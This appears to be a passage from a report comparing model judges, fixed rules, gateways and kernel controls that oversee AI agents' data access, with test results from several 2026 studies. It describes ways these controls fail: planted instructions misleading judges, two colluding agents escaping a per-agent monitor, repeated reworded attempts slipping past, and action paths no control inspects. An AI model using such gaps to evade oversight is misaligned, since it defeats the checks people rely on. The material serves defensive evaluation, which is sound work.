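In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested models on database permissions. They added four roles to each of 233 databases, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. A fixed program determined which of about 55,000 queries each role could run. In one setup, a single model read the permissions and either wrote the query or refused. In the other, one model wrote the query and another checked it.

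Moving the checking to a separate call raised the share of forbidden requests that GPT-4o-mini refused from 76% to 95% on the harder set of databases. But about a quarter of the checker's refusals were wrong, and longer policies made every system less reliable. The models tested were small and are now old. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) found a similar weakness in models trained to recognise roles, which rejected obvious outsiders almost every time but caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches.

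Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test, in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which an agent proposes an action, such as a refund. Each scenario has four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. For instance, a refund might be permitted in one version because a manager has delegated the authority to issue it, and forbidden in another because she has since withdrawn that authority. The action is permitted in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a judge can't score well by treating all refunds as dangerous. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

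Jing and colleagues tested eight judges on 160 of these versions. They also gave three of the judges 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that apply formal access rules, and checked the judges' answers against those of the programs.

| Judge | Forbidden actions approved in scenarios (of 80) | Lawful actions approved in scenarios (of 80) | Forbidden formal requests approved (of 448) | Lawful formal requests approved (of 767) |
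|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning before it answers | 0 | 80 | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly | 6 | 65 | 261 | 656 |

The larger Qwen model made 11 mistakes in 1,375 decisions. It is a mid-sized model with open weights, which a company could run on its own machines. Its one wrong approval let a man view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

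Most of the other judges did much worse. Nemotron, a safety model from NVIDIA, approved 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard approved 72, but it looks for harmful content and can't apply a company's policy. In a scenario where data could be delivered only once and only for a stated purpose, five of the eight judges approved both forbidden versions. A company therefore can't assume that a product sold as a guardrail can judge whether an action is permitted.

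Each judge received the policy and all the relevant evidence, already gathered, which also limits what the perfect scores show. Jing and colleagues later encoded the scenarios' policies and facts in formal logic, and ordinary programs reproduced the experts' labels in 198 of the 200 versions. The test therefore shows that a good model can read permissions written in plain language, which saves the work of encoding them. It is weaker evidence that a model can interpret a word like "need", on which experts might disagree.

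*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) comes closer to testing that kind of judgement. It compared models' decisions with 14,682 decisions by smartphone users about whether an app should have a permission. The models agreed with the majority in up to 86% of cases. Telling a model about a user's preferences brought its decisions closer to that user's, but could make them less safe because people tend to grant too much access. A judge that learns from an employee's past approvals could do the same.

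Agents are also getting better at respecting a refusal. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 each faced 100 retail cases twice, once with approval and once with a rejection. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of the approved actions and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and neither carried out any of the rejected ones. But a clear rejection is easier to handle than Jana's email, where nobody has said yes or no.

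### How Anthropic and OpenAI review coding agents

Two AI companies now use model judges in widely used coding agents, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. Both companies introduced a judge because people had stopped paying attention to requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Some users had switched the checks off.

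Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The agent can read files and edit its own project without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools go to a judge, originally the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return.

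The judge works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Only blocked actions go to the second stage, where the same model reasons about the case before deciding. If it still refuses the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Most of the more than 20 default rules concern damage to software, but several cover sending internal data outside, searching for passwords and sharing data with a service that the user never named. By default, the judge treats only the current code repository as trusted, but a company can add its own systems and destinations. Anthropic has added rules since the launch about where secrets and confidential information may go, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A program now also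 checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and passes the result to the judge.

OpenAI's version for its agent Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 run inside the sandbox and 720 need to cross its boundary. A separate Codex agent reviews the 720 and approves 713. After the seven refusals, the main agent finds another approach in four cases and asks the user in three.

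The reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking when the feature launched. Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as another obstacle. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact transcript, and its default policy forbids sending private data to untrusted destinations. Companies can write their own policy.

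| Company and test | Cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Anthropic: real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% allowed |
| Anthropic: invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% allowed |
| Anthropic, August 2026: dangerous commands in a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% allowed |
| OpenAI: requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% blocked |
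| OpenAI: invented actions that went beyond the user's request | Not given | 9.7% allowed |
| OpenAI: invented attacks through planted instructions | Not given | 0.7% allowed |

The companies tested different cases, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The 17% is the most realistic miss rate because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they consider most of the extra misses minor.

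Anthropic's strongest argument is a comparison with people. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough that a good model judge is probably a stronger safeguard than a tired employee approving requests.

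Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to attack agents with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the judge could make little difference. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference in the same test. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

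Neither company has published error rates for agents that handle customer records. Anthropic's design also leaves a gap in data governance. Its judge doesn't review ordinary file reads, so it controls where information goes more than what the agent sees.

### Judging the refund email

A judge for Jana's email could base its questions on contextual integrity. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a judge that checks each proposed flow of information between agents. It considers whom the information is about, what kind it is, the roles of the sender and recipient, and the terms on which it may be shared. It also considers the recipient's task and what the recipient has already received, because a fact that is harmless alone can be harmful when combined with others. The judge permits only information that suits the purpose and reveals no more than necessary.

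For the refund email, it would need these facts:

| Fact | Possible source | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee asked for | Her own messages | Blocking an email she requested |
| What the email contains | The tool call | Missing names in the text or an attachment |
| Who Jana is and what she is working on | Staff directory, contract records | Trusting a contractor who has left |
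| Where the figures came from | The data platform's labels and query log | Treating customer records as public |
| What Jana already has | A log of earlier messages | Missing a disclosure spread over several emails |

If the draft gives only the €105,000 total, the judge can connect "the audit" with Jana's contract and allow the draft. If the agent has attached 3,000 customers' names, the judge can refuse and explain that the audit needs only totals. The agent can then remove the attachment. If the address belongs to a stranger and came from a customer's name field, the judge should notice that the employee never mentioned that address.

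To limit what the agent reads, the judge would also have to review the query. It could compare the query with the employee's request and tell the agent to leave out customers' names if the request doesn't require them, which the database can't determine. The judge still couldn't detect stale figures unless someone supplied their date.

### When the judge is wrong, inconsistent or misled

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where a model judge let a risky action through, the judge had identified the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Similarly, "send Jana what she needs" could be mistaken for permission to send the customer list. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

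The designers respond by limiting the damage a wrong decision can do. Anthropic now lists sending data or secrets outside among the actions the judge should never approve, even if the user asks. This rule would stop some of the worst leaks, but it could also block a legitimate email to Jana. OpenAI combines its reviewer with fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones, so a mistake by the reviewer can't open a blocked destination.

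Inconsistency is harder to excuse in an access control. Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B three times on the same 160 versions, with some randomness in its answers. It approved 3, 0 and 14 of the forbidden actions, and 57, 41 and 71 of the lawful ones. The larger Qwen3.5-27B was much more consistent, even without reasoning first. It approved 1, 0 and 2 of the forbidden actions, and 73 or 74 of the lawful ones each time.

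Removing the randomness doesn't fully solve the problem, because small changes to the prompt can still change the decision. In one run without randomness, Qwen3.5-9B approved a $75 refund by someone with authority to refund up to $100. It refused the same refund when Jing and colleagues asked for a more detailed answer in a fixed format. Another format produced so many unreadable answers that the system blocked 125 of the 160 requests by default. The system let no forbidden action through, so its security would look excellent to anyone who counted only blocked violations.

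Adding a second judge has drawbacks too. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each formal request, they eliminated the one wrong approval but lost 171 correct ones. GuardAgent writes code, which makes the last step repeatable. A company could have people review the code once and then reuse it, but it would then be relying on a fixed rule again.

False text can also mislead a judge. A customer's name field might contain "the auditor has approved full records", or the agent might argue that Jana has seen the data before. Anthropic therefore withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from the judge. If planted text leads the agent to try to send out a file of passwords, the judge sees only the attempt to send them to an address the user never mentioned. Anthropic found that including the withheld text made the judge worse at catching overeager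 actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. Anthropic separately scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic accepts that limiting the judge's inputs has a drawback. The judge can't tell whether the agent found an identifier in a real record or made it up. In the refund task, it could read the email but not the query's results, so it couldn't check that the €105,000 came from the database. The argument for using a model as the judge is that it can use context, and limiting its inputs removes some of that context.

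A better compromise is to give the judge more facts, but only from sources that an attacker can't easily write to. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented cases, Anthropic gave the judge facts such as whether a code repository was public, along with its new rules on handling data. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For Jana's email, a program could look up her contract and the data's labels and pass them to the judge, which would not receive the name field. The judge would then depend on the same labels and directories as a fixed rule, but it could still interpret the employee's request and the wording of the email.

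Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that their testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. They also say the reviewer doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Even an honest agent and a careful judge can miss a leak that no single action reveals, like the two totals that exposed Novak's refund. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), eight of nine models never flagged similar violations when they judged one action at a time, but most caught all of them when they could compare two complete runs.

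## How much of an agent's activity each control can see

A judge needs complete records of two runs to compare them in full, but a control records only the actions that pass through it. The four views differ on where to place the control. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure what a control can check from each position.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. These include calls to remote tools, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections and work that one agent hands to another. They compiled the list with help from two AI models and don't prove that it is complete.

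They then compare eight placements for a control. At one end there is no control at all. At the other, the control sits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles requests to open files, start programs and use the network. An action can have one of three outcomes:

- Checked: the action crossed an enforcement point.
- Prevented: something outside the policy blocked the action, such as a network filter that refuses all unapproved connections.
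- Bypassed: the action met neither an enforcement point nor a block.

"Checked" means only that the control had a chance to allow or block an action. An email full of card numbers counts as checked even if a badly written rule lets it through.

The counts below come from the paper's path-by-path predictions. Some outcomes depend on how a company has connected its systems.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
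|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permission checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
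| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths cross no enforcement point below the kernel. Gateways and harness checks inspect requests to use tools, and Toyoda and colleagues conclude that these paths produce no request that either would inspect. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives the company more detail about each remote call, but the counts stay the same. One of the five is debatable because the paper also says that path includes a tool call, so a harness that checks its own tools before running them might cover it.

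The number of paths is a poor guide to the share of an agent's actions that a control checks. If the refund agent has only a query tool and an email tool, both on remote servers, all its tool calls use the one path that the simplest gateway checks, so that gateway could have full coverage. A coding agent on an employee's laptop does much of its work by other paths, so the same gateway would miss most of it. A company can therefore raise coverage by taking tools away from an agent as well as by adding controls.

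### What the tests measured

guardscope works in two stages. It first analyses a control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check, citing the files that support each verdict. It then runs the control with a real harness and replays the same 15 actions each time, with no language model involved.

Before measurement starts, the control must refuse an action its policy forbids. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would seem to have missed everything. A separate sensor records what the kernel does during the run, and guardscope compares the control's log with that record. If the control logged a refusal but the kernel carried out the action anyway, guardscope reports the failure.

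The 15 replayed actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis alone. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, open network connections or access credentials.

One test combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. This combination checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. The widest gateway placement also checked the seven tool calls, and its network block prevented two of those eight actions, leaving six. The simplest gateway had the same counts with a second harness.

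The kernel-level control, ActPlane, also checked seven of the 15 actions, but none of them were actions that the harness checks had covered. It missed every tool call and one network action. By these counts, the two controls together would have covered 14 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, though they didn't test this pair together.

The paper also says that the runs confirmed its predictions, but this overstates the result for the kernel control. Its table predicts that a kernel control can check tool calls, and ActPlane checked none. The paper explains that a kernel control covers only the operations its developers have connected it to, so the 13 paths in the table are an upper limit. ActPlane was the only kernel-level control tested, and it failed to load on two other kernel versions the researchers tried.

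### What the kernel can't read

A control in the kernel can record which file a program opened, which address it contacted and which program started it. It can't identify what the data contained, or which tool or session the operation belonged to. In the refund task, it might record a connection to the database followed by one to the mail service. The record wouldn't show whether the query was for card numbers or who received the email, and it would also include activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. Because the control must run on the agent's machine, a company can't install one where a supplier hosts the agent.

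*ActPlane* (2026), the paper behind the control, makes the opposite criticism of checks on tool calls, that they cover what the agent asks a tool to do but not what the tool does once it starts. This criticism applies to rule engines such as FORGE, but less to Tether, which records what a command does to files and the network.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two kinds of information, the agent's purpose and its low-level actions, for software-engineering agents. The system intercepts a tool's requests to the operating system before the kernel carries them out. Fixed rules decide the common requests. For the rest, a language model uses the task and the tool call to judge whether each request is safe and whether the task needs it. The system reuses each decision if the same request recurs in that run. The harder decisions again depend on a model judge.

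A company can also block what it can't inspect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which proposes a repair for the stop controls in agent frameworks, calls complete coverage "an assumption, not a guarantee", because developers may forget to connect a tool to the gate. It proposes having the operating system refuse outside connections from any tool that doesn't go through the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with a visible error instead of silently leaking data. The method works only on Linux, and it needs further rules for data that leaves through shared files.

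Blocking suits data governance well because a company can stop a message from leaving by an unapproved route without understanding its contents. However, a block that is too broad will also stop useful tools.

### The refund task from each position

An independent guardian depends on what each platform passes to it. Microsoft documents a preview feature that connects Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, to an outside guardian. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the guardian the user's latest request, recent messages, the results of earlier tool calls and the proposed inputs for the new one. It doesn't use the guardian for its older "classic" agents, which follow fixed steps. If the guardian doesn't reply within one second, the tool runs by default.

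A guardian may analyse only part of the data it receives. CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs, according to the company's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. It could find a card number in the refund email, because the email's text is an input to the email tool. It couldn't compare the email with the query's results, even though Copilot Studio sends them.

The connection also limits what the guardian can do. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block", so if a company's rule is to redact card numbers, CrowdStrike reports the number and lets the email go unchanged. The same rule could protect data on one platform and only record the leak on another, which weakens Gartner's promise of one policy across all platforms.

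| Control | The query | The 3,000 rows it returns | The email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data platform | Full text and the identity behind it | Yes | No |
| Gateway | If the company routes the query tool through it | If it also inspects replies | If the company routes the email tool through it |
| Fixed rules in the harness | Yes | If the engine records tool results | Yes |
| Independent guardian (CrowdStrike in Copilot Studio) | Tool name and inputs | No | Tool name and inputs |
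| Model judge (as in Claude Code) | If the harness sends the call for review | No | If the harness sends the call for review |
| Kernel control | A connection to the database | No contents | A connection to the mail service |

How much a model judge can see depends on whether it runs in a gateway, a harness or an independent guardian. Fixed rules in the harness have the best view of this task, because they can connect the query to the email, but they apply only to agents whose developers have installed them. The data platform has the narrowest view but the most reliable one, because every query to the live customer table goes through it, even one from an agent that nobody approved.

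### Agents that no inventory lists

The table applies only if the company knows the refund agent exists. If a colleague writes her own version as a short script and runs it on her laptop, the script may never connect to the gateway, the guardian or the approved harness.

CrowdStrike, a security vendor, claims that a Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 on its computers (Columbus, 2026, *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*). CrowdStrike used the figure to introduce the product that counted them. Gartner estimated that the average Fortune 500 company had fewer than 15 agents in 2025, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

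Surveys suggest that companies overestimate how much they know about their agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, a vendor, 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% claimed high visibility into their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half the organisations must have said both. In another vendor's survey of more than 380 professionals, only 12.5% could consistently trace what their agents did from the first instruction to the outcome (ITPro, *AI agents have a mind of their own*).

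Public auditors have less to gain from alarming results, and they also find gaps:

- In Australia, all 10 New South Wales agencies that the state's auditors examined keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.
- GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, found the tax service's AI inventory incomplete. The missing entries included several tools that contractors were to supply for building criminal cases, as GAO explains in the full report.
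- MeriTalk reports that the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general couldn't verify that department's inventory, because it relied on staff reporting their own tools.

These audits cover AI in general, so they don't show how many agents are missing. But an organisation that can't list the AI tools it bought is unlikely to have a full list of the agents its staff built. APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms and found that their systems for managing identity and access hadn't yet adjusted to agents. It also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, often with only a written policy to stop them.

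Software can find some of these agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a free detector they had built for Windows computers. They ran the test five times on one machine, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which did the same things as an agent but connected to an ordinary online service instead of a language model. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all three twins. The detector also checks which service a program contacts, how the user has configured it and what is installed on the computer. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of the five runs.

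Canale and Soulis acknowledge that those results make the detector look better than it is, because they had used some of the test cases to correct it and scanned each agent seconds after it started. When they scanned an agent that worked in short bursts at random moments, the detector found it in only 15 of 40 scans. It also missed all three agents in a separate set of hard cases. No single type of evidence revealed every kind of agent, so an inventory that relies on one source, such as a list of installed software, will miss some agents.

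A company can list an agent without having any control that covers it. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that the vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents. Of the agents connected to a sensitive service, 99.4% had no verified control against data loss on that connection. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but could still have working credentials. Some of these run only once a quarter, so deleting every inactive agent would remove a few useful ones.

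Unregistered agents are another reason to put controls in the data platform. If the colleague's script queries the customer table with her own login, the database still applies her row filter and column mask. This protection ends if she first exports the table to a spreadsheet for the script to read.

### Coverage figures for named products

The dispute over placement continues partly because customers can't compare products. Bigeye's list of supported agents shows where its guardian connects, but not what share of each agent's actions it checks. CrowdStrike's page is more useful because it lists the information the product ignores, but it covers only one connection and gives no measurements.

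Toyoda and colleagues propose that developers use guardscope's test to publish which paths their products inspect. The test records the exact versions of the harness, the control and the replayed actions, so anyone can repeat it. Toyoda's team has sorted dozens of systems by placement, but mostly from documentation and source code. To compare products fairly, testers would need to run the remaining 11 paths and publish the outcomes for each named product and set-up. For data governance, they should also report queries, results and outgoing messages separately, because a single percentage could hide the fact that a guardian checks every query but no emails.

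guardscope's kernel sensor can't be used where a supplier hosts the agent, but the refund task leaves other records. Suppose a company runs 100 refund tasks on three suppliers' platforms. The database's log shows 130 queries and the mail server's log shows 100 emails. If an independent guardian has records of all 130 queries but only 60 of the emails, it has missed 40% of the messages that could carry customer data out. If it matches both logs on all three platforms, Gartner's case for an independent layer becomes much stronger.

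## How accurate and how costly AI judgement is beside fixed rules

A control that checks every query and email can still make wrong decisions. Supporters of fixed rules doubt that a model's judgement is reliable enough to block or permit an action, or worth the delay. The tests of GuardAgent, ShieldAgent and the AI laboratories' reviewers mostly compare model judges with each other or with people, but several studies from 2026 compare model judges with simpler controls on the same tasks.

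### One message or the whole history

*ORBIT* compares its guardian, which reads an agent's whole message history, with a monitor that receives only a single message or tool call. Both run on GPT-5 Nano, a small model, and block any action whose suspicion score (from 0 to 1) reaches a threshold.

In the main test, several agents repaired faults in a shared code project. In 50 runs one agent worked for an attacker, and another 50 runs had no attacker. ORBIT counts successful attacks and wrongly blocked actions, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate per action.

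| Control | Threshold | Attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Wrong blocks in 50 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36 | 0 |
| Monitor | 0.5 | 6 | 27 |
| Guardian | 0.5 | 6 | 31 |
| Monitor | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Guardian | 0.8 | 12 | 5 |
| Monitor | 0.9 | 15 | 3 |
| Guardian | 0.9 | 16 | 4 |

The history made almost no difference, because a dangerous edit to a program often looks dangerous by itself. The history didn't help against two agents working together either. Those attacks succeeded in 15 of 50 runs with no control, 15 with the monitor and 17 with the guardian. Each agent's actions looked harmless, and the guardian keeps a separate log for each agent, so it never saw their actions together. ORBIT's attacks follow fixed templates, and a real attacker who adapted to the judge would probably do better.

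Like the dangerous edit, an email with 3,000 card numbers in it is a problem anyone can see without knowing what came before. Seeing the problem with Novak's refund takes two totals. A log should help there if the judge can use it, but *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it can. A model judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. With three steps of context it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%, so the extra context mostly made it flag more runs, whether or not they were safe.

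### A charter for each agent

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system that they built and tested at Oracle. It suits a version of the refund task where one agent queries the database and another sends the email.

The company writes a charter for each agent, setting out the agent's job, the formats and content it may receive and send, and the abilities it may use. The email agent's charter might allow it to write only to the recipient named in the request and include only what the message needs.

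Local checks run inside each agent that the company can modify. They consist of three judges, all using the open model Gemma 4. One checks the user's messages for attempts to manipulate the agent, another checks tool results for planted instructions, and the third assesses whether the user wanted the proposed action.

A system-level policy connects the charters by listing the agents, specifying which may send messages to which, and setting the response to a violation. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and abilities, while a model checks whether a message's content fits the charters of its sender and receiver. The system can allow the action, return it to the agent with feedback, ask the user, or block it. If the checks disagree, the strictest response applies.

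Kachuee and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra with the parts switched on and off. The last column below shows results on AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data in healthcare, finance, legal and corporate work.

| Checks in use | All attacks that succeeded | AgentLeak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 23.1% |
| Fixed system checks | 26.4% | 22.8% |
| Model system checks | 21.7% | 5.7% |
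| Local checks | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Local and model system checks | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Everything | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The fixed checks blocked very few attacks, because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. In one case, an attacker turned a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The fixed checks and the local checks let the altered request through, but the model that compared it with the charter blocked it.

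The overall column is unfair to the system-level checks, though, because more than a third of the 6,615 attacks try to make the agent waste computing time, and the charter for those tasks contains no restrictions to enforce. The AgentLeak column is a better guide to data governance, but there each charter listed the allowed and forbidden fields for that particular case, an advantage that few companies could give the model.

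The fixed checks are also a weak example of their kind, since they include no row filter or data-flow rule. In the same study, Kachuee and colleagues ran a stronger example, their own version of FIDES, the data-flow system that came before FORGE. FIDES stores untrusted data where the planning model can't read it and gives the model only references to it.

| With GPT-5.6 Terra | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
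|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak attacks that succeeded | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentLeak harmless tasks completed | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| Malicious-tool attacks that succeeded | 13.2% | 39.3% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 80.7% | 49.1% |

FIDES also let no private data out with the two other agent models, while MAS-Guard let 3.8% and 17.0% of the attacks succeed. So the data-flow design was better at preventing leaks, while the model judges were better at spotting tools the agent shouldn't use and interfered less with ordinary work. Agents completed only about a fifth of AgentLeak's harmless tasks under either system, so neither result represents an office where agents work reliably.

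MAS-Guard had little effect on harmless work. Completion fell from 50.0% to 48.4% across all six benchmarks, a drop within the margin of error. The model did make mistakes. In one harmless case, it blocked a document request that contained only authorised fields because it judged that the agent was collecting too much.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

The difference in accuracy between fixed rules and AI judges depends heavily on which rules a study chooses. *StepShield* (2026) compared an AI judge with rules that search for suspicious patterns. The rules caught 86% of violations but wrongly flagged 78% of harmless runs, too many for practical use. The judge caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 5.6%.

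*AgentTrust* (2026) starts from much better rules. On 630 actions, those rules missed 6.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 2.1% of permitted actions. Adding a model judge cut the misses to 0.3% but raised the false alarms to 4.8%. The paper attributes the increase to caution, because the model lacked information about the project's policy and about which systems were only for testing. A June follow-up, *AgentTrust: A Self-Improving Trust Layer for AI-Agent Actions* (2026), lets the judge overrule the rules only when its confidence is high. Misses then fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

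The follow-up also includes a test set made up mainly of attacks that depend on intent. On this set, the rules were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 85.2% for four model judges. AgentTrust's rules match patterns in the text of an action, so they can recognise a command that wipes a disk, but an email that sends customers' names to Jana contains no pattern for them to match.

A model can lose its advantage over fixed rules when a written policy settles the question. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model once to turn a written policy into fixed rules, then verifies the rules and applies them without a model. Over 250 simulated tasks, the number of tasks the agent completed didn't differ significantly between this approach and having a model check each action that would change something. The checks took 347 model calls, while applying the fixed rules took none. FORGE's mistranslated cancellation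 policy shows that the one-off translation still needs careful testing.

A judge's accuracy on one set of violations is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta that companies use in their products. The model caught 85% of the violations in one collection, with a 9% false alarm rate, but only 54% of AgentDojo's planted instructions, with a 10% false alarm rate.

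### When violations are rare

Violations are far more common in test sets than in ordinary work. In SafetyDrift, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs broke a rule. In an invented example of ordinary work, a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 100 are violations, and its guardian detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
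| 100 violations | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 permitted actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are real. The guardian is working normally, but there are so many permitted actions that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the violations.

The same thing happens with measured rates. At StepShield's violation rate of 8.1%, 60% of the model judge's alerts are real. If the same judge were used at the imaginary company, it would raise about 56,000 false alarms a day, and 0.17% of its alerts would be real.

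*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates this effect for several detectors. One has a good score, 0.879 out of 1, on the usual measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The choice of harmless runs matters about as much. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts are real if the harmless runs are ordinary, and 3.9% if they are all difficult cases.

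Automatic blocking can still be worthwhile at these error rates if violations are harmful enough. With 105 false alarms for each real violation, a violation must do more than 105 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked action. Emailing 3,000 card numbers to a stranger easily exceeds that threshold, but including one unnecessary name in a summary for a colleague probably doesn't. A company could therefore have the same guardian block outgoing bulk data but only log minor oversharing.

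Having people review the alerts would take many staff and could still let most violations through. If each of the 10,094 alerts takes two minutes, the company needs 42 full-time reviewers, and only about one alert in a hundred will be a real violation. If the reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop 13 of the 95 violations that the guardian had caught. Trained security staff who could read the guardian's reasons should do much better, but they would also get tired.

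*ScopeJudge* (2026) weighs the two kinds of mistake differently, counting a missed violation as harm done and a false alarm as an interruption that adds to reviewers' fatigue. It recommends choosing between two settings, one that catches most violations cheaply and one that catches as many as possible before false alarms overwhelm the real ones.

A guardian can also return the action to the agent with a reason. In ORBIT, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless runs at the lowest threshold, yet the agents found other ways to proceed and completed about as many tasks as before. False alarms therefore do little harm when there is another way to do the job. Often there isn't one for an email, so if the guardian blocks the summary, the accountant doesn't get it. Retrying also helps an agent that an attacker controls. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its mistakes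 are independent, ten differently worded attempts have a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

A detector needs a much stricter threshold if a single alert stops the whole agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a leak detector at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless calls. Because an agent makes many calls in a task, 59% of tasks would have at least one flag. The paper therefore sets a separate threshold for halting agents, which would stop at most 5% of the tasks in which the agent refused to leak.

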